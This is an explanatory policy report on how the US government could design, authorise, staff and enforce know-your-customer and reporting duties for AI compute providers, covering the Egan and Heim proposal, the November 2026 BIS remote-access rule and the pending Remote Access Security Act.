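# What a government needs to design, run and enforce a reporting scheme for AI compute providers

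## What the scheme asks of compute providers and of government

A reporting scheme for AI compute providers requires companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to find out who their biggest customers are, keep records on them and report certain cases to a government regulator. The scheme is modeled on banking rules. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a US bank must establish who a customer is, and who owns that customer, before and while doing business with them. It must also report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury.

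The idea carries over to AI because training the most capable models takes so much computing power that few companies can supply it, and those companies already measure each customer's usage for billing.

The fullest proposal is Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), addressed to the US government. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They worried that customers in China could rent over the internet the chips that US export controls stopped them from buying, and that officials knew little about who was training models with dangerous capabilities. No US rule at the time required cloud companies to verify who was renting their AI chips.

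### Compute, and why developers rent it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. In training, a model learns from a large body of data. Inference is running the trained model to answer users' requests. Both happen on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, in data centres that hold thousands of them.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains why so many developers rent these chips. A data centre has high upfront costs, and an operator with very large halls pays less per chip for power, land and cooling than a single developer would. Training a large model also requires chips that sit close together on a fast network, so a developer cannot easily combine spare capacity from different places. The usual arrangement is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing, storage and networking and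 runs its own software on top. The proposals use "compute provider" to mean any company that gives others access to compute on a large scale, usually a cloud company or a data-centre operator.

In early 2024, Google trained its models in its own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon, which supplied their compute. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider that owns the developer, or profits from its progress, has an unusually strong reason to misreport.

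### What a provider knows from the bill

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as the multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of these steps. Providers charge by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), and they know which type of chip the customer had and how fast it can go. That is enough for an estimate:

operations ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × top speed of the chip × share of top speed achieved

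If the provider sets the last factor to 1, the result is the most that the customer could have done.

Heim and Egan (2023) calculated what a run of 10²⁶ operations would require in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls. At 40% of top speed, the run would take about 48,000 H100 chips 60 days. That is about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $350 million at the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour. A provider would hardly overlook such a customer, since in 2023 anyone who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate for them.

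Export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which measures how powerful a chip is but not how long it runs. It multiplies the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that 12,000,000 TPP, the trigger in a BIS rule of November 2026, equals about 750 H100s. At 40% of top speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A limit in TPP therefore covers quite different customers from a limit in total operations, and a regulator has to know which limit it wants.

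Billing records also have gaps. Customers supply their own names, addresses and card details and can fake them, although Heim and colleagues judge the record of hardware and hours very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. That record does not show what the chips were used for. Egan and Heim estimate that trial runs and refinements can bring a developer's total use to two to four times what the training itself takes, so an invoice for 10²⁶ operations may cover a model whose training took only a quarter of that.

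Distinguishing training from inference requires further data, such as network traffic. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data with one another and send little outside, while inference sends a steady stream of answers to users. Providers often already collect such data to keep their clusters working properly, according to Heim and colleagues' interviews with six of them. In one research project, software trained on such data distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough in practice, because some of the errors would lead to false reports to a regulator.

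### The scheme step by step

The scheme's duties apply above a threshold amount of compute. Egan and Heim express it in total operations because a provider can work that out from its own billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data. They don't set a number, but suggest starting at about the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, which would have covered a handful of models at the time. Two months later, in their comment to BIS, they backed a much higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. That threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, and no existing model reached it, so the regulator might have had no customers to look at in its first months.

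Either threshold would date quickly. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to 12 months. At that pace, training runs would grow between eightfold and 64-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold would cover more and more customers. But with better algorithms, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute and stay under the threshold. Egan and Heim also allow for raising the threshold if society gets better at coping with the risks. They want government to review it regularly, in consultation with industry.

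The provider has to establish a customer's identity before the customer crosses the threshold. Egan and Heim's draft list of possible requirements, offered for consultation, includes proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. The provider also has to identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who ultimately owns or controls the company. FinCEN's definition covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. For each of these people, the provider would record date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity number, and check what it can against government registries. The customer also states in broad terms what it wants the compute for and, where relevant, who it will sublet the compute to.

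Customers do not always know in advance how much they will use, so the provider keeps a running count of chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. For the 60-day run above, the warnings would come on day 30 and day 48, which leaves twelve days to finish the checks. A customer that reaches the threshold before passing them loses access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than a frontier developer or far more than the threshold. That seems right for honest customers, but someone who wants to stay hidden can split a project into parts that each fall below the threshold, which banks call structuring, and spread the parts over several providers. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch this, though US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

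Crossing the threshold does not by itself lead to a report. The provider reports a customer to the government only if the customer fits a "high-risk" profile that the government has defined. Possible factors include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence;
- owners, directors, board members or internet addresses with ties to a country of concern;
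- money from an unclear source;
- a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day need.

An American developer with known owners and ordinary funding could therefore train a very large model without appearing in any report, unless its order were extraordinary even by the field's standards. This fits poorly with the aim of showing officials who is working at the frontier. The records partly make up for this, because providers must document each case in which they supplied or refused compute above the threshold, and investigators can ask for those files later.

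The government also needs the power to direct a provider to pause or end access for any customer that violates the scheme, as Egan and Heim propose. Renting compute has an advantage over selling chips here, because a provider can cut off a remote user at any time but nobody can recall a chip after export. Egan and Heim also recommend that export rules forbid providers from supplying above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List without a licence.

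### What the scheme leaves out

Small models fall outside the scheme by design. Some specialised models need little compute but already help with cyberattacks or raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Egan and Heim leave these to other safeguards because, they argue, a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm the regulator with information and burden many harmless companies.

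Egan and Heim also focus on training rather than inference. Their scheme does not target a customer that rents thousands of chips only to run a finished model, however many people use the model or whatever they do with it. Training and inference are harder to separate in practice, because a raw count of chip-hours includes both. The scheme also leaves out companies that train on their own chips. Egan and Heim think including them could be desirable, but leave the question to further research.

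### What it asks of government

Egan and Heim recommend a new unit in the Department of Commerce responsible for AI regulatory policy. It would design the scheme with industry, then run, update and enforce it. It would draw on expertise from BIS, FinCEN and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, as well as from AI companies and researchers. It would also work with the Department of Defense on national security needs and with the Department of State on winning support abroad. Heim and colleagues later made a similar recommendation.

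The 2023 paper spends two paragraphs on all this. They give no headcount and no budget, and the only figures for what a regulator costs are FinCEN's, in a box about banking. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Egan and Heim hand the government a good deal of work. They expect providers to know far more about the technology than the officials who oversee them, and they want outside expertise as a guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. With what the two later papers add, the regulator has eight jobs:

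1. Obtain legal authority. Egan and Heim would begin with a presidential executive order, and they think a new one likely necessary to reach hardware suppliers and companies that train in-house.
2. Write the rules with industry. Someone has to decide what proof of identity is enough and what makes a customer high-risk; Commerce made a start in January 2024 with a proposed rule on foreign cloud customers.
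3. Set the threshold and revise it, which means following how much compute new models take and how fast algorithms improve.
4. Receive and analyse reports. Heim and Egan would add figures every six months on how much compute each region of the world is renting below the threshold, since a sudden rise could be a sign of structuring.
5. Check the providers. A provider that never looks for high-risk customers sends in no reports, and from the outside it looks the same as one that has none. Heim and colleagues call for spot checks, and for closer scrutiny where provider and developer are the same firm or close partners.
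6. Investigate suspected violations, including shell companies that hide a customer's real owner and undisclosed resale of compute. Egan and Heim suggest rewards for whistleblowers.
7. Penalise. Egan and Heim want penalties large enough to matter for deliberate breaches, alongside coaching for companies that are trying to comply.
8. Work with other states, so that customers do not simply move to a country without such rules. In the longer run Egan and Heim hope for an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

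As of December 2026, US law covers only part of what the scheme would require. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the November BIS rule, under which exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS also expects the exporters to keep records of that data centre's customer checks. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce clearer authority over the renting of chips abroad, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but had not cleared the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*.

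## Legal powers and the choice of agency

The first of the regulator's eight jobs is to obtain legal authority, and no single US law provides all of it. Officials have used several older laws written for other purposes, most of which cover only exported hardware or foreign customers. The choice of agency therefore depends heavily on what each agency's statutes allow it to do.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

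BIS's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Export Administration Regulations apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology (technical know-how such as designs). An export occurs when someone ships or transmits an item out of the country. A customer in Beijing who rents chips in Virginia receives no such item. The chips stay in Virginia, and the customer sends code and data over the internet and gets results back.

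BIS drew this conclusion in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the regulations apply. It reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, but BIS held in a January 2011 opinion that a cloud provider does not export what its customers put on its machines. The provider therefore needed no licences for the foreign technicians who maintained those machines.

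BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software that foreigners used on a US server, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A provider could still need a licence if it handed over any of these, but not if it supplied only computing power.

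The gap became important once BIS began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. That wording did not mention rented compute, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, partly because data centres there could rent Chinese companies the chips they could not buy.

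### Emergency powers and the customers they miss

A different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president regulate the service itself. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can regulate or block dealings in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and can demand records and reports about them. President Trump used this power in January 2021 for Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying the foreign customers of US IaaS providers. It also allowed Commerce to forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for places with a record of malicious cyber activity.

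That is a sound basis for checking foreign customers' identities and keeping records about them, but a weaker one for requiring reports on AI training. The order rests on an emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks, so the government has to connect each duty to that threat. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI made the connection by asking for reports when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The connection would be harder to make for a model whose main danger is biological.

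Commerce's 2024 proposed cloud rule took customer verification from Executive Order 13984 and training reports from Biden's order. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. This removed the specific instruction to collect training reports, but Executive Order 13984 and its instruction to verify customers remained in force.

These powers do not cover American customers. A provider has to check every customer to identify the foreign ones, but its duties largely end once it establishes that a customer and its owners are American. The powers also do not cover a US company that trains on its own chips with no foreign party involved.

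For domestic companies, the nearest existing power is section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require reports and records from any person, and inspect premises, to administer the Act, which includes studying the industries on which national defence depends. In his order, Biden used this power to ask for reports from AI developers and owners of very large computing clusters. In September 2024 BIS proposed making those reports quarterly. The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at top speed, and it applied whether the owner rented out the chips or used them for its own training.

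The proposal lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order, but it shows what the Defense Production Act might support. A future president could ask for such reports again. Opponents would again object that Congress wrote the Act to secure defence supplies, not to monitor AI research. Section 705 covers obtaining information and does not plainly allow an official to make a provider refuse a customer. The maximum penalty for withholding a report is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which is small beside a training run that costs $350 million. The section also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

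A full reporting scheme therefore needs a new statute. The statute would have to cover customers of any nationality and companies that train models in-house. It would also have to let the regulator set the threshold by rule, inspect providers and order a pause. Executive orders could start part of the scheme sooner, but the next president can revoke them in a day.

### The Remote Access Security Act

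Congress has been working on a narrower bill, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons, two from each party, sponsor the Senate version, S. 3519, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

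The House bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items already under the export regulations, as Latham & Watkins explain in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). That power would apply to a controlled chip whatever service runs on it. The Senate text depends more on a definition of "cloud infrastructure services", which the think tank IAPS considers too narrow and, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, recommends that the Senate expand. Providers can package the same chips in many ways, so if the definition covers only some of the packages, a provider can avoid it by selling the same computing power in another form.

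The Carnegie Endowment describes industry groups and foreign governments as wary of a sweeping new power over a service that crosses borders.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that the Act would also bring some foreign access to US-hosted compute under export controls, and that implementing it would require more KYC-style checks. BIS would still have to specify those checks. The Act would not cover American customers or in-house training, because the power concerns access by foreigners.

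The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule without waiting for the Act, and the rule took effect before public comment. It attaches conditions to the chips when they leave the United States and for as long as they stay abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims the main control at overseas data centres that serve companies with headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The control also covers data centres that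 serve a subsidiary elsewhere if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

The trigger is access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, or roughly 750 H100s. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up what all such companies receive at a data centre. If an operator in Japan rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 400 to another, neither reaches the limit alone, but together they have about 14,400,000 TPP. A supplier who knows this needs a licence before it ships the operator any further advanced chips. The limit is less than half of what companies could have exported without a licence, as a low-volume order, under Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded.

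Moving one of those customers to another building would not avoid the limit, because BIS also counts capacity across "linked data centres", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough. The test does not appear to cover a customer that rents 500 chips from each of two unrelated operators. Neither operator would cross the limit, so neither would have to tell BIS about the customer.

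The duty to investigate begins with the supplier, typically whoever sells the chips or servers. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use. The supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows, so a supplier cannot defend itself by declining to ask.

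The checks extend beyond the data centre's direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. A chip seller may therefore have to ask whom its data-centre customers' own clients train models for or provide them to. Holland & Knight also interpret the rule as defining an ultimate parent by control as well as ownership, so a simple company-registry search is not enough.

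A supplier that ships without a licence must send the recipient a notice warning that providing compute above the limit to restricted companies will require one. Whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain the licence, and the notice must say so. According to National Law Review, the supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. The duties continue after delivery. If the Japanese operator begins with one Chinese customer and later adds the second, the operator itself needs authorisation, even though no chip has moved. Overseas data centres run by US companies are not exempt.

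Data centres that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", as quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS will judge each application case by case.

### Mostly licensing, with some reporting

BIS does receive regular information under two parts of the rule. The first concerns commercial recommender systems, such as the software that an online shop uses to rank products. A data centre can supply unlimited compute to a restricted company for such a system without needing a licence, if the system does nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. BIS learns from the filing that the arrangement exists, but someone would still have to check that the chips are not also used to train a language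 model.

The second concerns Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to restricted users. Sending advanced chips there now requires a licence. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, each report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its export classification and TPP, the quantity and the date.

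These monthly reports could give BIS a useful picture of where the chips are, but they may not show who rents them. If a US cloud company installs 20,000 chips in Malaysia, BIS will know about the chips, but it will receive a list of customers only if it interprets "additional end users" to include renters.

For everyone else, the rule produces licence applications and private files in which the supplier keeps evidence of its checks in case BIS asks for it. A French start-up that rents 50,000 chips in Norway to train a frontier model will not appear in any filing under the data-centre control if it has no restricted owner or client. An American developer that rents the same number in Texas will not appear either, because the control covers only data centres abroad. Egan and Heim's scheme would at least make the provider identify both customers and keep a record that investigators could request.

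Officials also do different work under the two designs. A licensing officer decides whether to allow a particular transaction, while an analyst in a reporting unit looks through many small pieces of information, most of them about lawful customers, for the few that matter. BIS can use licences to impose customer checks. Its January 2026 conditions for selling certain chips to China require the recipient to run rigorous KYC procedures against unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). But such conditions bind only companies that need a licence, so they cannot produce a general record of who is using large amounts of compute.

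### Does the statute support the rule?

BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", in a line The Vanguard USA cites from TechCrunch. The case for that view is fairly strong when a chip is about to leave the country. BIS has controlled exports by end use for decades. It can block a chip shipment to a weapons laboratory, and blocking one to a data centre that serves Chinese developers looks similar because the regulated act in both cases is the shipment.

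The legal case looks weaker for chips that have already arrived. BIS treats a change in their use as a "transfer (in-country)", a term its regulations already define to include a change in an item's end use within a foreign country. But the effect is that an operator needs permission to sell a service that BIS had said since 2009 was outside the regulations. WilmerHale add that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. They also find that no specific prohibition supports the 90-day duty and that "significant" computing power is not defined for that purpose, although BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP limit.

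BIS also says that the October 2023 phrase "for an entity" has always covered a restricted company that bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's compute remotely. Companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", according to the preamble quoted by Holland & Knight. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that this reading makes years of apparently lawful business illegal after the fact. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

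The objection based on BIS's past conduct seems the strongest of these. A company that read the 2009 opinion and the 2023 rule together had good reason to think that renting was lawful, and BIS did little to correct it. The courts may not settle the matter soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the statute that companies usually use to challenge regulations. The first real test may come when BIS penalises someone who contests the penalty in court. In that case, judges would not give BIS's reading of an unclear law the deference that they gave agencies before 2024.

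Doubtful legal authority weakens a reporting scheme even if the courts eventually side with the government, because the scheme depends on providers coming forward with suspicions about their own customers. A provider that expects officials to reinterpret old rules against it will consult its lawyers before telling the officials anything.

### Who should run the scheme

The new Commerce unit that Egan and Heim propose is one of several bodies that could run the scheme. BIS already has a rule to administer. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Congress could also create a body modelled on FinCEN, or leave the work to states such as New York, whose Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act provides for a frontier-AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

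| Host | Legal powers | Technical knowledge | Secrecy | Independence | Conflict with other goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Commerce unit | None of its own yet; Commerce could delegate its emergency powers over foreign customers | Would have to hire, but could borrow from BIS and NIST | Depends on the new statute | Answers to the Commerce Secretary | Sits in a department that promotes US business |
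| BIS | Licences, records, inspections and penalties for exports; almost none over purely domestic service | Knows chips and supply chains; cloud usage is newer to it | Export law restricts release of what companies submit | Answers to the Commerce Secretary | Must weigh security against US technology sales |
| CAISI at NIST | No regulatory powers; works with developers by agreement | Strongest on models and testing | Handles company secrets under agreements | Reputation for neutral technical work, but also under Commerce | Enforcement could cost it developers' cooperation |
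| Body modelled on FinCEN | Needs its own version of the Bank Secrecy Act | Ownership and suspicious patterns; would have to learn compute | Could copy the ban on telling customers about reports | Depends on where Congress puts it | Fewest commercial duties |
| New York's office | State law on frontier developers, not a customer-checking law for compute providers | New, within an experienced financial supervisor | State confidentiality law; no routine access to federal intelligence | Its department's head is the governor's appointee | State economic interests; no role in foreign policy |

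CAISI is the easiest agency to rule out as host. Developers let it test their models by agreement, and they would probably share less with an office that could also fine them or cut off their compute. The scheme would still need CAISI's advice, for example on when better algorithms have made a threshold obsolete.

Unlike most of the alternatives, New York's office is backed by a statute. That statute, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no enforcement record yet. Its parent department recovers its running costs from the companies it supervises, which makes a regulator less dependent on the annual budget. New York could use the office to learn what frontier developers are doing, but it is poorly placed to trace a Chinese customer through a shell company in Singapore or to negotiate with Malaysia about a data centre there.

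FinCEN is an attractive legal model. The Bank Secrecy Act protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file and forbids them to tip off the customer, and compute providers would want similar rules. FinCEN itself is harder to copy because it leaves most bank examinations to the agencies that already supervise banks for other reasons. No agency regularly examines cloud companies in this way, so a compute version of FinCEN would need its own inspectors or a partner that has them.

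The two remaining options are both in the Commerce Department. BIS can start soonest because it already has the rule, the licensing system and enforcement agents, and it knows the companies that sell the chips. If Congress passed only the Remote Access Security Act, BIS would be the obvious place for the resulting customer checks. But the delays and staff losses that have troubled its existing work would affect the new work too.

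A more serious problem with BIS is that providers may hesitate to share doubts about a valuable customer, because an export-control agency uses what it learns to grant or refuse permission, and BIS could respond by refusing a licence for the provider's own chips. BIS's mission, as stated in its announcement of the November rule, also combines national security with economic objectives and "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". These goals often agree, but a large overseas data centre full of American chips can serve the economic objectives while endangering national security.

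A separate Commerce unit would still face that conflict, because it would answer to the same secretary. But it would have only one job, and a director whom Congress could question about it. The unit would also need to cover American customers, who don't fit naturally within an export agency. The main drawback is duplication, since a provider could have to send the same ownership documents to two offices in one department. On balance, Egan and Heim's choice still looks right for a full scheme, provided that Congress gives the unit its own powers. Otherwise the unit would have to rely on BIS's authority or an executive order, and making it separate would change little.

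### A rule that BIS did not write

A single host agency would still share control with other parts of government, as it did with the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for coordinating security policy. Other departments often help shape a regulation, but an agency rarely announces that somebody else wrote its rule. WilmerHale take the sentence as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

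BIS gave no reason for adding the phrase, so the split is an inference. Either way, BIS has to decide the licence applications, answer companies' questions and defend the rule in court. An operator that wants to know what "significant" means before 17 February will ask BIS, whose officials may have to consult the people who chose the word. If the rule fails, the people who wrote it and the BIS officials who administer it can blame each other.

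Treasury's role is also odd because Commerce ordinarily sends license applications to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but not to Treasury. Unless the government has made a special arrangement, Treasury will have written the rule but have no routine part in the licensing decisions that determine how it applies in practice.

### Agreements with other agencies

The ordinary licensing process is worth copying in one respect, because it makes clear who decides when departments disagree. The other departments get 30 days to respond to an application, and disagreements go to a committee that Commerce chairs, with appeals to more senior officials. A host for the reporting scheme would need similar written terms with each partner and should settle them before the first reports arrive.

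The agreement with BIS should let a provider submit ownership documents once for both purposes. It should also state when BIS may use a customer report in a licensing case, since that will affect how frank providers are. NIST would need a fixed date for its advice on the threshold, because training compute could double between annual reviews.

FinCEN and the intelligence agencies can help find the people behind a shell company, but each has limits. Since March 2025, FinCEN's ownership registry has required information only from foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, so a shell company formed in Delaware does not have to appear in it. Intelligence agencies may know more about the owner, but the unit might be unable to share a classified lead with the provider that has to act on it. The unit's agreement with those agencies should set out what it may tell a provider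 when a lead is classified, even if that is only to hold an account for further checks.

The State Department would handle talks with other governments, and the Justice Department would handle any criminal prosecution. State will sometimes want to delay action to protect a negotiation, and Justice to avoid alerting a suspect. One official therefore needs the power to sign orders pausing a customer's access, and a deadline of days for deciding whether to do so. In Heim and Egan's example of a 60-day training run, two successive 30-day reviews would not end until the day the model was finished.

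## Writing the rules with industry

A statute can settle who writes the rules but leave most of their content open, including who checks a customer that rents through a reseller. Egan and Heim want the government to fill in that content through co-design, in which officials work out the rules with outside experts and the companies that must follow them, but keep the final decision. Some of the open questions require the providers' technical knowledge, but others are not technical.

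### What providers know and what government must decide

Officials cannot tell from outside what a provider already knows about its customers. When the Commerce Department asked in 2021, commenters replied that providers collect no standard set of data before opening an account, though most require an email address and a payment method. Providers know more about their largest customers, because those customers usually negotiate with a sales team. Their orders also specify the type of cluster and how its chips connect, which tend to differ between training and inference. Egan and Heim suggest starting with that information, since a provider can use it without looking at the customer's code. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data, and a rule requiring them to look would in effect ban the product.

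Providers disagree about how much they can see of their customers' work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting and internet companies, told Commerce that providers cannot monitor what customers run and so cannot know when one is training an AI model. Yet the providers whom Heim and colleagues interviewed often collected network data that can help reveal training. Both accounts may be accurate, because the operator of a large AI cluster has a reason to study traffic among thousands of linked chips and a small web host does not. Officials should look at real logs from several kinds of provider before they write a duty that depends on them.

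The cost of a check relative to revenue also depends on the customer. Commerce put the cost at $39, while the coalition cited a survey of banks that found reviews cost $500 to $4,500 each. Even $39 is nearly four months' revenue from a customer who pays $10 a month for a small server, while $4,500 is about a thousandth of 1% of the revenue from a customer who spends $350 million on a training run. Providers can tell officials how many customers of each kind they have.

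Resellers make it harder to decide who should check customers. If a cloud company in Virginia sells capacity to a firm in Dubai, which rents it to a developer in a third country, the Virginia company may have no contact or payment details for the developer. The Dubai firm has those details but may refuse to share them, because the Virginia company could use them to win the customer. Before officials can assign the duty to check customers, they need providers and resellers to explain who holds which information.

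Government should decide on its own who counts as high-risk, because the decision draws on intelligence and foreign policy and because providers have a conflict of interest. Semafor, a news site, gave the example of a start-up that rents Microsoft's computers to build a rival to ChatGPT. Microsoft, a major investor in ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, might have to report the start-up to the government. A provider that helped write the high-risk profile could shape it to fit its competitors.

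The same goes for penalties, although providers can usefully say which mistakes an honest company is likely to make.

Setting the threshold requires input from both industry and government. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told BIS that a high threshold misses smaller models with dangerous capabilities, while a low one flags more than anyone can review. Providers can count how many of their customers would cross each possible threshold, but government should judge how many cases the unit can handle and how much risk the country should accept below the threshold.

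### The 2024 proposed cloud rule

Most US regulations go through a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days, and answers the main points when it issues the final rule. BIS can skip this for export controls, and in November 2026 it took comments on its remote access rule only after the rule had taken effect. Notice and comment starts late, when officials have already committed to a text. The proposed cloud rule is an example of the problems this can cause.

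Commerce consulted early on part of its scheme. In September 2021, eight months after President Trump's order on foreign cloud customers, it asked for views and received 21 comments, many of them favourable. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that providers may not bear the social costs of letting customers stay anonymous, so they have too little reason to check who their customers are. Commerce also dropped the collection of national identity numbers from its draft after commenters persuaded it that this was unnecessary and would be a heavy burden.

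The Bureau of Industry and Security published the full draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), in January 2024, more than two years later. It would have required every US provider of infrastructure as a service to run a written customer identification programme. The provider would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and establish whether the customer and its beneficial owners were American. For foreign customers, the provider would verify the information and keep the records until two years after the account closed or was last used. Every year, it would also certify to Commerce that the programme was up to date and report how often it had failed to verify a customer.

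Foreign resellers would have needed their own customer identification programmes. If one did not comply, the US provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship. A provider could have avoided the identification duties, but not the duty to report AI training, by persuading Commerce that it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse of its services.

The AI part required a report whenever a provider knew that a foreign customer's order could result in the training of a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The draft did not define how large, and Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions later in "interpretive rules", which agencies can issue without taking comments. The 2021 consultation had not covered AI training either, because that duty came from Biden's later order, which gave Commerce about 90 days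 to propose it.

#### What the comments said

The broadest complaint was about scope. The draft covered any service on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined", and Commerce said this included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages near their readers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared it would also cover blogging platforms and online photo storage. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The coalition thought a census category with more than 17,000 companies fitted the definition better.

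The identification duties had no compute threshold, so they applied even to someone renting a single small server. Telling foreigners from Americans was also a problem. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a civil-liberties group, noted that a driver's licence would not prove that a customer was a "US person", since foreign visitors can get one. Providers would have to ask for passports or green cards, and many would keep copies in case of an audit. CDT wanted providers to destroy the copies promptly after use.

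Egan and Heim's scheme largely avoids both problems because it does not use nationality to decide who gets checked and would require documents from only a few very large customers.

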